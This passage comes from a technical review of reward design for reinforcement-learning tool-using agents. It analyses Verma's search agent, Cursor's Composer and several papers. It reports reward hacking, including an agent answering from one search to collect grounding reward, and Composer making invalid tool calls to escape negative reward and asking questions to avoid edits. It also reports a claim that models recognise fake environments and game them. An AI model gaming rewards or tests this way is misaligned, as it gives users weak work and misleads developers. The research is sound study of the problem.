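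| Term | Sign | What the program computes it from | What Verma wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (F1) | + | Word overlap between the answer and the reference answer | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | + | Word overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Guessing from memory |
| Cost | − | Number of tool calls or turns | Excessive searching |
| Redundancy | − | Similarity between queries, duplicate queries | Repeated searches |
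| Action validity | − | Malformed tool calls and parsing errors | Drift away from the call format |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "San Francisco, California" and the agent answers "San Francisco", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The same answer scores 0 under exact match.

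The reward was a weighted sum,

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,G - w_c\,C - w_r\,D - w_a\,M$$

where $G$ is grounding, $C$ cost, $D$ redundancy and $M$ malformed actions. Verma gives the four auxiliary weights only as symbols, so nobody can work out from the chapter how much accuracy the agent could profitably give up.

The run went as follows.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match (average) | Grounding | Queries |
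|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | Under control |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1302 | Collapse | Bad | Misleading | Not given |
| 1416 | Collapse again | Bad | Not given | Not given |

At step 1302 the outputs had grown so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1416. Verma concluded that the reward's structure was at fault, because the agent could earn the easy behavioural reward without doing the harder task of answering correctly. On this view, changing the weights would only replace one exploit with another.

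### Two events in one run

Verma writes that reward and accuracy separated at step 1302, with the reward still climbing. But Verma's table shows that exact match had already fallen by step 1000, and that the training score also collapsed at step 1302. These look like two events, which may have different causes. Between steps 500 and 1000, the agent got worse at the task while its training score rose, which fits the pattern of reward hacking. The collapse around step 1302 doesn't fit that pattern, because the training score fell along with exact match.

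The evidence for hacking in the earlier period is fairly good. At step 1000, about 80% of held-out answers failed exact match, while grounding was about 88%. If the 88% is a share of answers and both figures describe the same questions, at least 68% of the answers were grounded but failed exact match, and the grounding term would have rewarded all of them. The training score of 0.50 also suggests that much of the reward did not come from correct answers, although training questions may be easier than held-out ones and F1 gives partial credit.

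Verma describes the exploit as searching a lot, which doesn't fit the table, where the agent made about one query at step 1000. An agent that searches once and answers in the words of the retrieved passages will do well on every auxiliary term, because the cost penalty is small, a single query can't duplicate another, and one set of passages is enough to copy from.

It will also fail many questions that need two searches, such as the one in *Search-R1* about where a single's distributor is based. That would explain a fall in average accuracy, since several of Verma's test sets consist of such questions and the earlier change in the turn limit showed how much they depend on extra searches. Verma later diagnosed failures on one of these sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and listed "lazy collapse" as the main one late in training. So the agent probably exploited the reward by doing too little. Accuracy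 by number of searches would test this directly, but Verma does not publish it for this run.

The training reward used F1 but the held-out test used exact match, so some of the fall could be a change in how the agent worded its answers. An agent that drifted towards longer answers padded with words from the passage could keep much of its F1 and its grounding while its exact-match score fell. In a sample record in the book, the answer begins "Ouagadougou is the capital" and scores 0 on exact match and 0.31 on F1. A held-out F1 curve would separate a change in wording from a loss of accuracy.

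The timeline does not give the number of questions behind each average, and Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per test set. With six sets of that size, the drop of 6.9 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two results as independent samples, which is at most weak evidence of a real decline. With 500 questions per set, the drop would be more than six standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance.

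The second collapse is weaker evidence than Verma takes it to be. It makes the length limit an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that the reward was to blame rather than something else that stayed the same, such as the learning rate or the optimisation method. The step numbers also suggest that Verma resumed the earlier run, in which case the model may still have been damaged from the first collapse.

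### The gate Verma put in its place

Verma's repair multiplies the auxiliary terms by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,\big(w_g\,G - w_c\,C - w_r\,D - w_a\,M\big), \qquad g(F_1) = F_1 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

The fraction is the sigmoid function, and the product, known as SiLU or Swish, has no learned parameters. The table lists its values and the total reward for an answer whose auxiliary terms add up to 0.4, a figure chosen here for illustration.

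| F1 | Gate | Reward with the plain sum | Reward with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

With the plain sum, a completely wrong answer that copies its words from a passage receives a reward of 0.40, more than an ungrounded answer with an F1 of 0.3. With the gate, the wrong answer receives no reward, but some incentive to trade accuracy for auxiliary reward remains, as it does with any gate.

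The sigmoid contributes little here because it only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the auxiliary terms by F1 alone would have much the same effect. The gate also passes only 73% of the auxiliary reward on a perfect answer, so any comparison with the plain sum is partly a comparison between larger and smaller auxiliary weights.

Verma argues that the gate has to be smooth, because a hard switch between 0 and 1 would make the reward impossible to differentiate and the updates unstable. This argument fails. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. The gradient they estimate is

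$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout, $A(\tau)$ its advantage and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the model gives it. The derivative acts on that probability. The reward enters only as a number inside $A$, and it can jump as sharply as it likes. F1 itself jumps whenever a word changes.

Graded scores can still help by separating wrong answers that a yes-or-no score would treat alike, but the ungated F1 term already does this, whatever the shape of the gate. The smooth gate adds some auxiliary reward for partly right answers. This is useful only if grounding a partly right answer leads towards a right one, and Verma reports no run that compares a smooth gate with a hard one.

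Later in the book, Verma also changes the advice on which terms to gate. The search agent's reward gates everything, including the penalty for malformed calls. For long web tasks, Verma recommends leaving format, safety and loop penalties ungated, because an agent that fails every attempt still has to learn to make calls that run. Efficiency and path quality stay gated. The agent receives progress rewards only when a program confirms that the state has changed, for example that a form field now contains the right value.

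### What happened when Verma removed parts of the reward

Verma tested the final design by changing one part at a time. Four changes to its structure led to clear outcomes, by Verma's account:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, no auxiliary terms | Collapsed, with excessive searching; Verma stopped it around step 600 |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov removed | Survived, but swung up and down and got worse at multi-step questions |
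| Constant gate that does not depend on F1 | The worst of the four, in Verma's ranking |

Clip-Cov limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the model's output. The final agent used both Clip-Cov and the gate.

An agent trained with a plain sum declined here without collapsing, which casts doubt on Verma's conclusion that the sum's structure caused the collapse at step 1302. The likely difference is Clip-Cov, which this version presumably kept, since Verma tested its removal separately. If so, the agent avoided collapse with either Clip-Cov or the gate alone, and collapsed only in the original run, which apparently had neither. The sum may then explain the decline in accuracy, while the collapse also required an unstable training method. Verma comes close to this position when summing up the tests, writing that gating improves the quality of optimisation and not "bare survival".

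If the constant gate multiplies the auxiliary terms by a fixed number $k$, the reward becomes $F_1 + k\,(\dots)$, which is the plain sum with different weights. Yet Verma ranks it below the plain sum. Either the weights matter a good deal, contrary to the claim that adjusting them only moves the exploit, or the two results differ by chance. These appear to be single runs, and Verma calculates that detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each version. A single run also cannot establish that a method is stable.

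Verma's tests of the individual terms are mostly unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy term had not started. No completed run shows which term the first agent exploited. If accuracy fell because the agent did too little, removing the cost and redundancy penalties from the plain sum should bring both the number of searches and accuracy back up, and testing this would take little compute.

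Dropping the auxiliary terms altogether is risky, because training on F1 alone failed too. The agent searched more and more without getting more answers right. Since the reward did not favour searching, these were unnecessary calls that training failed to remove, not reward hacking. Verma attributes the survival of runs with richer rewards to their several terms, which pull the model in different directions and are unlikely to all stop providing a training signal at once. A simpler explanation is that auxiliary terms still provide a signal when every rollout in a group has the same F1. In those groups the auxiliary terms alone set the direction of training, which also allows reward hacking.

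It is hard to say how much the repair improved the agent. Verma evaluated the final agent twice on 500 questions per test set, and it averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in the other. The two evaluations may differ in the question files, the tool description, the way the program extracts answers, the checkpoint or the state of the search index. Verma does not explain the discrepancy and claims only that this version ranked best among related versions both times. The 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that defines the original failure. A change in the measurement set-up between steps 500 and 1000 could therefore have produced that fall by itself, though Verma does not report one.

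In a separate comparison with published results, Verma's agent averaged 28.2% across six test sets. The 3-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model, which Jin and colleagues trained on exact match alone, averaged 33.9%. Their batches were about eight times as large, so the gap doesn't show that composite rewards are worse. Still, Verma's run provides no evidence that the gated composite beats a simple outcome reward.

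### Collapse with no auxiliary terms to exploit

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for collapse. The researchers trained models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as a flight-booking system to carry out requests over several turns. The reward was 1 if the agent left the simulated system in the right state and its calls matched the reference path, and 0 otherwise, with no format bonus, grounding term or cost penalty.

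GRPO training still lowered the smaller model's average score from 3.5% to 0 and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%. The reward also fell suddenly, so this was not reward hacking.

The transcripts show how the smaller model's outputs broke down. Chat models use control tokens to mark structure, such as the start of a tool call or the end of the model's turn. Early in training, the model kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray tool-call markers began to appear inside ordinary replies. By the end, most outputs were just a marker opening a tool call and a marker ending the turn. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had inflated the probability of these tokens without erasing the underlying skill.

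To test whether the collapsed model had lost its ability to use tools, it was given tasks from a different benchmark, ACEBench, in two call formats. In the format used in training, it scored 0, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, compared with 26.0%. A model that had lost the ability should have failed in both formats. These scores cover only simple tasks. On multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format, both models scored 0, so those tasks could not show whether training had preserved the skill.

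The paper is less clear about what starts the inflation. An appendix suggests that the model cuts the interaction short to gain reward or avoid penalties, but under this reward an empty turn earns 0, the same as any other failure. Hao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with supervised training on reference solutions to tasks that every rollout had failed. The smaller model then reached 20.0%, or 25.75% when they added written analyses of its mistakes. The reference solutions contain well-formed calls, which fits their explanation, but the solutions also teach the model how to do the tasks. They did not test whether holding down the control tokens' probabilities would stop the collapse.

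Verma recorded a similar collapse in a coding agent with 14 billion parameters, which earned reward only when its code passed the tests. Within about 30 steps, its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens. Verma then added Clip-Cov and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the next version did not collapse. Collapse alone is therefore poor evidence of reward hacking, because it also happens when the reward has no auxiliary terms to exploit.

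Inflated control tokens might explain the search agent's collapse at step 1302, although Hao and colleagues' model ended up writing almost nothing, while Verma's agent wrote too much. This explanation fits the fall in accuracy by step 1000 poorly. The agent was still making about one search per question, and its answers overlapped heavily with the retrieved passages, so most of its calls must have been well formed. Running the step-1000 model in another call format would test this. If its accuracy stayed low there too, broken markup would not be the reason.

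### Exploits in Cursor's live training

Developers of commercial agents rarely publish training records of this kind. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is a partial exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for training its coding model, Composer. The method can produce a new version of the model every five hours. The post is undated, but AI Beat discussed it in March 2026 in *The agent learns to dodge*.

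One exploit came from a data-cleaning rule that discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid calls and so never received a negative reward. The post doesn't describe the training algorithm, but training likely lowered the probability of valid attempts that failed and never lowered the probability of invalid calls. Invalid calls would then make up a growing share of attempts on tasks where most valid attempts fail. The developers fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as failures.

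A review of the reward formula would not reveal this exploit, because the fault lay in the choice of which rollouts to score. Verma's gated reward has a milder version of the problem, because the gate cancels the penalty for malformed calls when F1 is 0. Neither design gives the agent a reason to keep its calls valid on the tasks it finds hardest.

In the other exploit, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code changes it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and the developers write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward unchanged. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

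Jackson and colleagues' post shows that both exploits arose in a commercial system, but they do not say how often either occurred or how much it hurt users. The post is also a company's account of problems it had already fixed. They report that an improved Composer 1.5 did better in a live comparison, where the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%. That measure can have the same weakness as the reward, because an agent that makes only safe edits and asks about the rest would probably have more of its edits kept.

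The developers argue that live training makes hacking harder to get away with, because a simulated environment records a higher score while real users object. Federico Cassano, the research lead on the next version of the model, gave some support for the point about simulated environments in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to raise its reward there. The claim about real users is less secure, because the clarifying questions went to real users and the developers say they found the problem by monitoring the edit rate.

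## Experiments that compare reward designs

To find out whether a reward caused a failure, researchers have to train another agent with a different reward and keep everything else the same. They have compared rewards in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but several of these experiments changed more than the reward.

### Paying for the outcome alone

The 1-or-0 reward that Zhao and colleagues used gives no separate credit for format or call syntax, so an agent can't exploit either. It also lets the agent take any route through a conversation, with any sequence of tool calls, and still earn the full score. Correct syntax still matters indirectly, because an agent whose calls don't run can't complete a task that depends on them.

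They trained on 165 retail and airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark TAU1-Bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer. On its successor, TAU2-Bench, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.3 on retail tasks, 45.4 on airline tasks and 28.3 on telecom tasks, which the training did not cover. They report that it matched or beat larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B across their benchmarks. A bare outcome reward can therefore work for a model that already has basic tool skills. These results don't show whether a composite reward would have done worse, because the rival models differ in size and training as well as reward.

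Jin and colleagues later varied the reward in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025). Adding a format term improved final performance, while rewarding intermediate retrieval made little difference. The format result gives reason to reconsider their earlier decision to leave that term out of *Search-R1*. The retrieval reward may have added little because a search agent usually needs the right passage to answer correctly, so the outcome term already rewards finding it.

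*ToolRL* (Qian et al.) varied the parts of its composite reward. A bonus for longer reasoning did not reliably improve tool calling and could hurt smaller models. Separate credit for tool names, parameter names and values worked better than coarser matching. Changing the scale of the reward terms gradually also worked better than changing it abruptly.

### A capped bonus that fades

Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, use a bonus for tool calls that starts high and then disappears. Their reward is

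$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \cdot \min(1,\; 0.1\,n) + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure, $n$ is the number of turns with a valid tool call, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0.1 if every turn has the right format and 0 otherwise. The weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and follows a cosine curve down to 0 at step $T = 200$:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

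At full strength ($\mu = 1$), a well-formatted wrong answer with ten calls scores −1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, and a well-formatted right answer with no calls scores 1.1. Every right answer outscores every wrong one, but as with *Tev*'s reward, this holds for single rollouts, not averages. A success is worth 2 points more than a failure, and ten calls are worth $\mu$. If an agent goes from no calls to ten, its success rate can therefore drop by up to $\mu/2$ before its average reward falls.

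| Training step | Weight $\mu$ | Wrong answer, ten calls | Right answer, no calls | Loss of success that ten calls can offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 50 points |
| 50 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.10 | 43 points |
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 1.10 | 25 points |
| 150 | 0.15 | −0.75 | 1.10 | 7 points |
| 200 | 0 | −0.90 | 1.10 | None |

The fading also depends on their subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If they did divide, a group of failures that differed only in their number of calls would produce the same advantages at a bonus weight of 0.15 as at 1, and the bonus would keep nearly its full effect in those groups until its weight was close to zero.

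Qin and colleagues compared no bonus, a constant bonus and a fading bonus, using a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while solving competition mathematics problems. Without a bonus, the agent's early programs failed because of missing imports, undefined variables and bad indentation, and it soon made fewer calls and went back to reasoning in text. With a constant bonus, it learned to use the tool but then kept adding calls until it ran out of context before submitting an answer, and accuracy fell. With the fading bonus, it learned to use the tool and accuracy did not later fall.

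The constant bonus may not be the only cause of the extra tool calls. The recipe also excludes rollouts that exceed the length limit from the update. If the constant-bonus run used this rule, training rewarded extra calls in the rollouts that finished but never penalized the rollouts that ran too long. Cursor's Composer exploited a similar gap when its developers discarded examples with invalid tool calls.

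Other experiments tested the fading bonus in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). The agents in these experiments also learned from replays of their own successful rollouts. GiGPO, in the table, is a variant of GRPO that adds advantages for individual steps.

| Model and method | Task | Success without bonus | Success with fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | Household | 77.3% | 88.9% |
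| 1.5B, GRPO | Shop | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | Household | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | Shop | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | Household | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| 7B, GRPO | Shop | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| 7B, GiGPO | Household | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| 7B, GiGPO | Shop | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The drop from 90.6% to 85.2%, apparently the strongest evidence against the bonus, may be a misprint. The 90.6% and all six of its sub-task scores are identical to those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Without that drop, the only clear loss is in the shop, with the larger model and GiGPO. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the bonus raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 points.

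On factual questions, the paper's 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 40.7% across seven question sets, compared with 38.5% for *Search-R1*. It did better on all four sets that need several searches and worse on two of the three that usually need one. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the paper reports averages of 49.3% for its agent and 49.1% for *Search-R1*, but the seven scores it lists for *Search-R1* average 47.1%, so the gain is about two points rather than 0.2.

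Both agents made more than 14 calls per question. The bonus is capped at ten calls and had disappeared by step 200 of a 300-step run, so the extra calls seem to have continued after the bonus ended. Qin and colleagues interpret the extra searches as breaking questions down and cross-checking answers. That may explain some of them, but these questions need a handful of searches at most. In mathematics, the Qwen2.5 agent averaged about seven turns with tool calls at the larger context limit, well below the cap.

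### Paying auxiliary terms only on right answers

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. It received a reward of 1 for a correct judgement and, only when the judgement was correct, up to 0.5 more for choosing the right tools.

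They then changed the reward in three ways. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model stopped using its tools, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. When they rewarded tool choice regardless of the verdict, the model searched too much in both training and evaluation, which they describe as reward hacking. Doubling the weight on tool choice while keeping the gate made no statistically significant difference. They report average accuracies of 89.6% and 86.9% for that last comparison, but neither matches the 91.3% in their main results.

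A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so it averages 0.5 under the verdict-only reward without searching. If the judge is also rewarded for tool choice whether or not its verdict is correct, a guesser that always picks the right tools averages 1.0, the same as a judge that never searches and is always right. The gate gives the tool reward only for correct verdicts, which lowers the guesser's average to 0.75. The average can't go lower because half the guesses are correct and receive the tool reward.

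The evidence for over-searching is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the comparison relies on training curves and a description of the behaviour, without call counts. The reported range for the ungated reward, −0.5 to 1.5, also implies that the tool term is capped, so it isn't clear what reward the extra searches earned. The agent may have searched widely so that the right tool would be among those it used.

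*GDPO* gives more quantitative results for a gated reward, although on mathematics without tools. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a length reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, similar to a cost term for an agent. They used both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward term separately. In the gated version, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

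| Length reward | Method | Accuracy on AIME | Over-long answers on AIME | Average accuracy, five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| On every answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| On correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| On every answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| On correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Without the gate, training with either GRPO or GDPO made the model less accurate on AIME, a hard competition. Adding the gate to GRPO recovered 3.1 points on AIME, but small losses on other benchmarks left the average unchanged. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 4.6 points on AIME and 1.4 on average. With either method, the gate also led the agent to write more over-long answers, so a developer who cares about length for its own sake has to weigh that against accuracy.

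Liu and colleagues also tried lowering the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. At 0.25, the share clearly rose. A large enough cut therefore changes the model's behaviour, which qualifies their claim that models often prioritise an easy objective whatever the weights.

The cancellation of weights in GRPO can't fully explain this, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising the terms and responded just as little. A likelier explanation is that keeping answers under 4,000 tokens is easy to learn, so half the reward is still enough to teach it. When Liu and colleagues added the gate, lowering the weight increased over-long answers more steadily, which would make it easier for a developer to adjust the balance.

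### Paying for progress only on failed attempts

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) turns the gate around. The Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use tools, with an outcome reward of 1 or 0 and a process score for partial progress. The process score is the share of items on a checklist that the rollout satisfies, and it counts only if the rollout fails:

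$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[r_i^{\text{out}} = 0\big]\, A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares a rollout's outcome with those of the whole group, while $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ compares a failed rollout's process score only with those of the other failures. The team reasons that a successful rollout already satisfies the whole checklist, so a process reward would count the same achievement twice. Failed rollouts differ in how close they came to success, and an agent can learn from those differences.

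Suppose one rollout in a group of four succeeds and the other three satisfy 90%, 60% and 30% of the checklist. The success has an advantage of +1.73, and each failure starts at −0.58. The process term then changes the failures' advantages to about +0.03, −0.58 and −1.19. The best failure's advantage is now slightly positive but still far below that of the success.

This design prevents an agent that has found the right answer from collecting more process reward by making extra calls, which is possible under a correctness gate. It also gives the agent something to learn from when every attempt fails. But the formula divides by the spread of the process scores, so in a group where every attempt fails, scores of 61%, 60% and 59% get the same advantages as scores of 90%, 60% and 30%. If a language model marks the checklist, a difference of one point could easily be noise.

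The team used this reward on only 64 hard tasks, mostly near misses, and deliberately reused them, so an error in one checklist would affect training repeatedly. The formula doesn't show how much restricting the process reward to failures matters. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model on the same tasks with the process reward on every rollout, and again with no process reward.

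The team used a more familiar composite reward for its search agent. A language model judges whether the answer is correct, a format term rewards answers that are easy to parse, and penalties apply to repeated queries and to searching beyond a set number of rounds. The team selected about 2,000 questions that the starting model had answered correctly in some of five attempts and incorrectly in others. This should reduce the number of groups in which every rollout has the same outcome and only the auxiliary terms can make the rewards differ.

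### Normalising each term separately

GRPO adds the reward terms together and then normalises the total. Liu and colleagues show that this can hide differences in reward, using a group of two rollouts with two yes-or-no terms. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So when one rollout satisfies neither term, the other gets the same advantage for satisfying both terms as for satisfying one.

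GDPO normalises each term within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is rollout $i$'s score on term $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that term's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. The method then rescales the results across the whole batch. With equal weights and before that rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1.

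GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that Liu and colleagues claim for it. In one of their examples, three rollouts each have a total reward of 1, two of them from one term and the third from the other. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. Each term's advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights the two terms cancel, so every rollout's total advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

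Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling with *ToolRL*'s reward and training data. They trained each version five times for 100 steps and evaluated it on BFCL-v3, the benchmark that Hao and colleagues also used.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
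| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, by 2.6 points of accuracy for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. Each version was run five times, more than in most of this literature, but the table gives only averages, not the variation between runs. On multi-turn tasks, GDPO led by about 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, but all the trained models scored below 5%. Because the models solved so few of these tasks, the results provide little evidence about agents that have to act on what a tool returns.

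The smaller model trained without the division never learned the format, yet its accuracy was within a point of ordinary GRPO's. Presumably the benchmark can parse a tool call even when the tags around it are wrong. A model can therefore make correct calls on this benchmark without learning the format, and a rise in the format score alone is poor evidence that an agent has become better at using tools.

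### When separate normalisation strengthens an easy term

Separate normalisation has a drawback that these experiments don't show. GRPO cancels the size of an auxiliary reward only when every rollout in the group has the same outcome, whereas GDPO cancels it whenever the auxiliary scores vary. Suppose one rollout gives the right answer without earning a bonus, and three give wrong answers but earn a bonus of 0.1. GRPO still favours the right answer, but in GDPO, if the two rewards have equal weight, they cancel after normalisation and all four rollouts get the same advantage.

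| Rollouts | Outcome reward | Bonus | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | 0 |
| Three wrong answers | 0 | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0 |

GRPO strongly favours the right answer. GDPO treats the bonus of 0.1 as if it were 1, so the two terms cancel exactly. A developer who wants the bonus to stay small has to give it a small weight $w_k$. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.56 and the wrong ones get −0.52. A developer who moved a reward from GRPO to GDPO without changing the small bonus would make the easy bonus much stronger without noticing.

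Liu and colleagues' coding experiments fit this concern. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short programs that passed every test. They then added an ungated reward of 1 for code that ran without errors, which is the usual execution-success term. These are averages over their four test sets:

| Reward | Method | Tests passed | Programs with errors |
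|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and gated length | GRPO | 60.9% | 21.0% |
| Tests and gated length | GDPO | 63.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus execution success | GRPO | 61.9% | 14.2% |
| The same, plus execution success | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.8% |

With GDPO, which puts every reward term on the same scale, adding an ungated auxiliary term reduced errors, but the share of tests passed fell on all four sets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With GRPO, the share rose on three of the four, and GDPO's 2.5-point lead nearly disappeared. Differences this small could be chance, and having more programs that run is a real benefit.

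Verma also tried GDPO, without success. One possible reason is that GDPO treats the reward terms equally, and the search agent's reward had four auxiliary terms that were easier to satisfy than the questions were to answer. But separate normalisation can work for search agents. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that send several queries at once and then write merged notes on the results.

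The agent earned the F1 score of its answer, plus 0.1 for averaging more than two queries per step and 0.1 if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its notes. It received neither bonus if its answer had an F1 of zero. In the example with one right and three wrong answers, this condition would have removed the wrong answers' bonuses, so separate normalisation could not have amplified them. However, a partly wrong answer can still earn the bonuses if it shares one word with the reference.

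The 3-billion-parameter chat model averaged an exact-match score of 0.416 over seven question sets and three runs. Without the bonus for the notes, the average fell to about 0.404, with lower scores on five sets, no change on one and a higher score on one. The bonus therefore probably helped a little. This doesn't show that the notes came from the search results, because an agent that can answer without searching can write that answer into its notes and still receive the bonus.

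### Why the results differ

When a reward has no term for tool use, training increases tool calls only if rollouts with calls already succeed more often than rollouts without them. In *Search-R1*, searches could supply missing facts from the start of training, and the number of searches grew. In Qin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the agent's first programs mostly produced errors while reasoning in text sometimes worked, so training discouraged the tool before the agent had learned to use it. Hu and colleagues' judge could get half its verdicts right by guessing, so searching could improve its accuracy less.

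A bonus for tool calls can keep an agent using its tools before the calls improve its results. Once they do, the outcome term is enough to sustain useful calls, and the bonus mainly increases the number of calls. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend a decay period close to zero for the bonus when a model already uses its tools well. Zhao and colleagues used worked examples before reinforcement learning to deal with calls that don't yet help, which may be why their outcome-only reward was enough. So a bonus can help one starting model and harm another on the same task.

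How much an auxiliary term reduces accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments with GRPO, training with the ungated length reward lowered three models' accuracy on AIME by 5.2 to 9.1 points, but changed it by only −0.7 to +0.5 points on MATH, an easier set. A developer who had tested only on MATH would have concluded that the length term had almost no effect on accuracy. A penalty for each tool call could also seem harmless if an agent's test questions rarely needed more than one search.

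The studies also measure different things. Zhao and colleagues' reward checks whether the task was completed, *ToolRL*'s reward compares calls with a reference, and Hu and colleagues' tool term scores which tools the judge chose. None of these scores depends on whether the agent used what a tool returned. Qin and colleagues' search agents became more accurate and made many calls, but their accuracy and call counts would be the same even if half of the fourteen searches had no effect on the answer.

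## Experiments that plant a misleading cue in the prompts

An agent can learn to call a tool for the wrong reason even when its reward is only the outcome term. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Spurious Tool Use* by planting a cue in some of an agent's training prompts. The cue was a short piece of text unrelated to whether the question needed a tool. They then tested whether the cue could make the agent call a tool on questions where that tool did not help.

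### One model, two tools and a tag

Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that could search the web and run Python code. The 1,000 training questions were split evenly between factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), which usually benefit from a search, and mathematics problems from DeepMath, which are better suited to Python. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, as graded by GPT-5 Nano, a small language model.

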